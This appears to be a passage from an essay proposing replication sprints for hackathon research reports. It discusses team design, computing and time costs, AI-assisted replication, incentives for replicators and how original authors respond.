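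A replication sprint could take 20 earlier reports and assign three teams to each. To avoid repeating the original team's mistakes, one team could rerun the original code, another could rescore the saved answers, and the third could design its own test from the headline claim alone. Because each team would check something different, organisers should publish the three results separately. If only the third test failed, the claim would probably be too broad or depend on the original prompts.

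Sixty teams would need $24,000 in computing credits at Apart Research's usual $400 per team. People's time would cost more. Teams in the study by Brodeur and colleagues worked on their reports for an average of 13 days, and about 8% took more than 100 days, typically because they found serious errors and had to discuss them with the original authors. 85% of teams had finished within a year of the first two events. Sprint reports are much shorter than economics papers, but many would still take more than a weekend to check.

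AI could reduce the work of replication. In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026), a human team spent about 45 hours reproducing one paper, and an AI system did about as well. The human team found that the paper left some details unclear, which tempts people to adjust the analysis until the numbers match. Sprint reports written in the last hours of a weekend probably leave out more details.

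Sprint participants might object that repeating someone else's experiment is a poor way to win a fellowship. The Replication Games attract people who want to learn, meet colleagues and improve their coding, and participants in the September 2026 event described in ZBW's *2nd Replication Games Münster* could submit their reports to open-access journals. But many of them already had academic careers, in which a publication can help them advance. Sprint organisers would have to offer prizes and fellowship places for good replications, and they might reasonably reply that a replication shows a person's care better than it shows their ideas. They could look for both by making replication one track of an ordinary hackathon.

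Prizes would create another problem if judges preferred dramatic failures, because some teams might search for an analysis that makes a result disappear. The Institute for Replication tries to prevent this by telling teams that their goal is not to prove a paper wrong. Writing a plan in advance only partly prevents it, since nearly every team that wrote one departed from it. Judges could score the design of a test before they see its result.

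Newcomers may also be poorly suited to checking other newcomers' work. In most of the analyses that Brodeur and colleagues commissioned, teams with more coding experience found results to be less robust, perhaps because they were better at spotting weak ones. A pass from an inexperienced team would therefore be only mildly reassuring. A failure could be the checkers' own mistake, as it may have been for the AI agent in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*. An experienced researcher should therefore review any failure before the organisers publish it.

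The original teams might not welcome a public refutation of something they wrote in two days as students. The Institute for Replication gives the original authors time to respond to each report before releasing it. It also lets replicators stay anonymous, and about 11% have done so. Disagreements remained for 23% of the papers, mostly about whether the new analyses were valid. None were about whether a coding error existed, though some were about how much it mattered.
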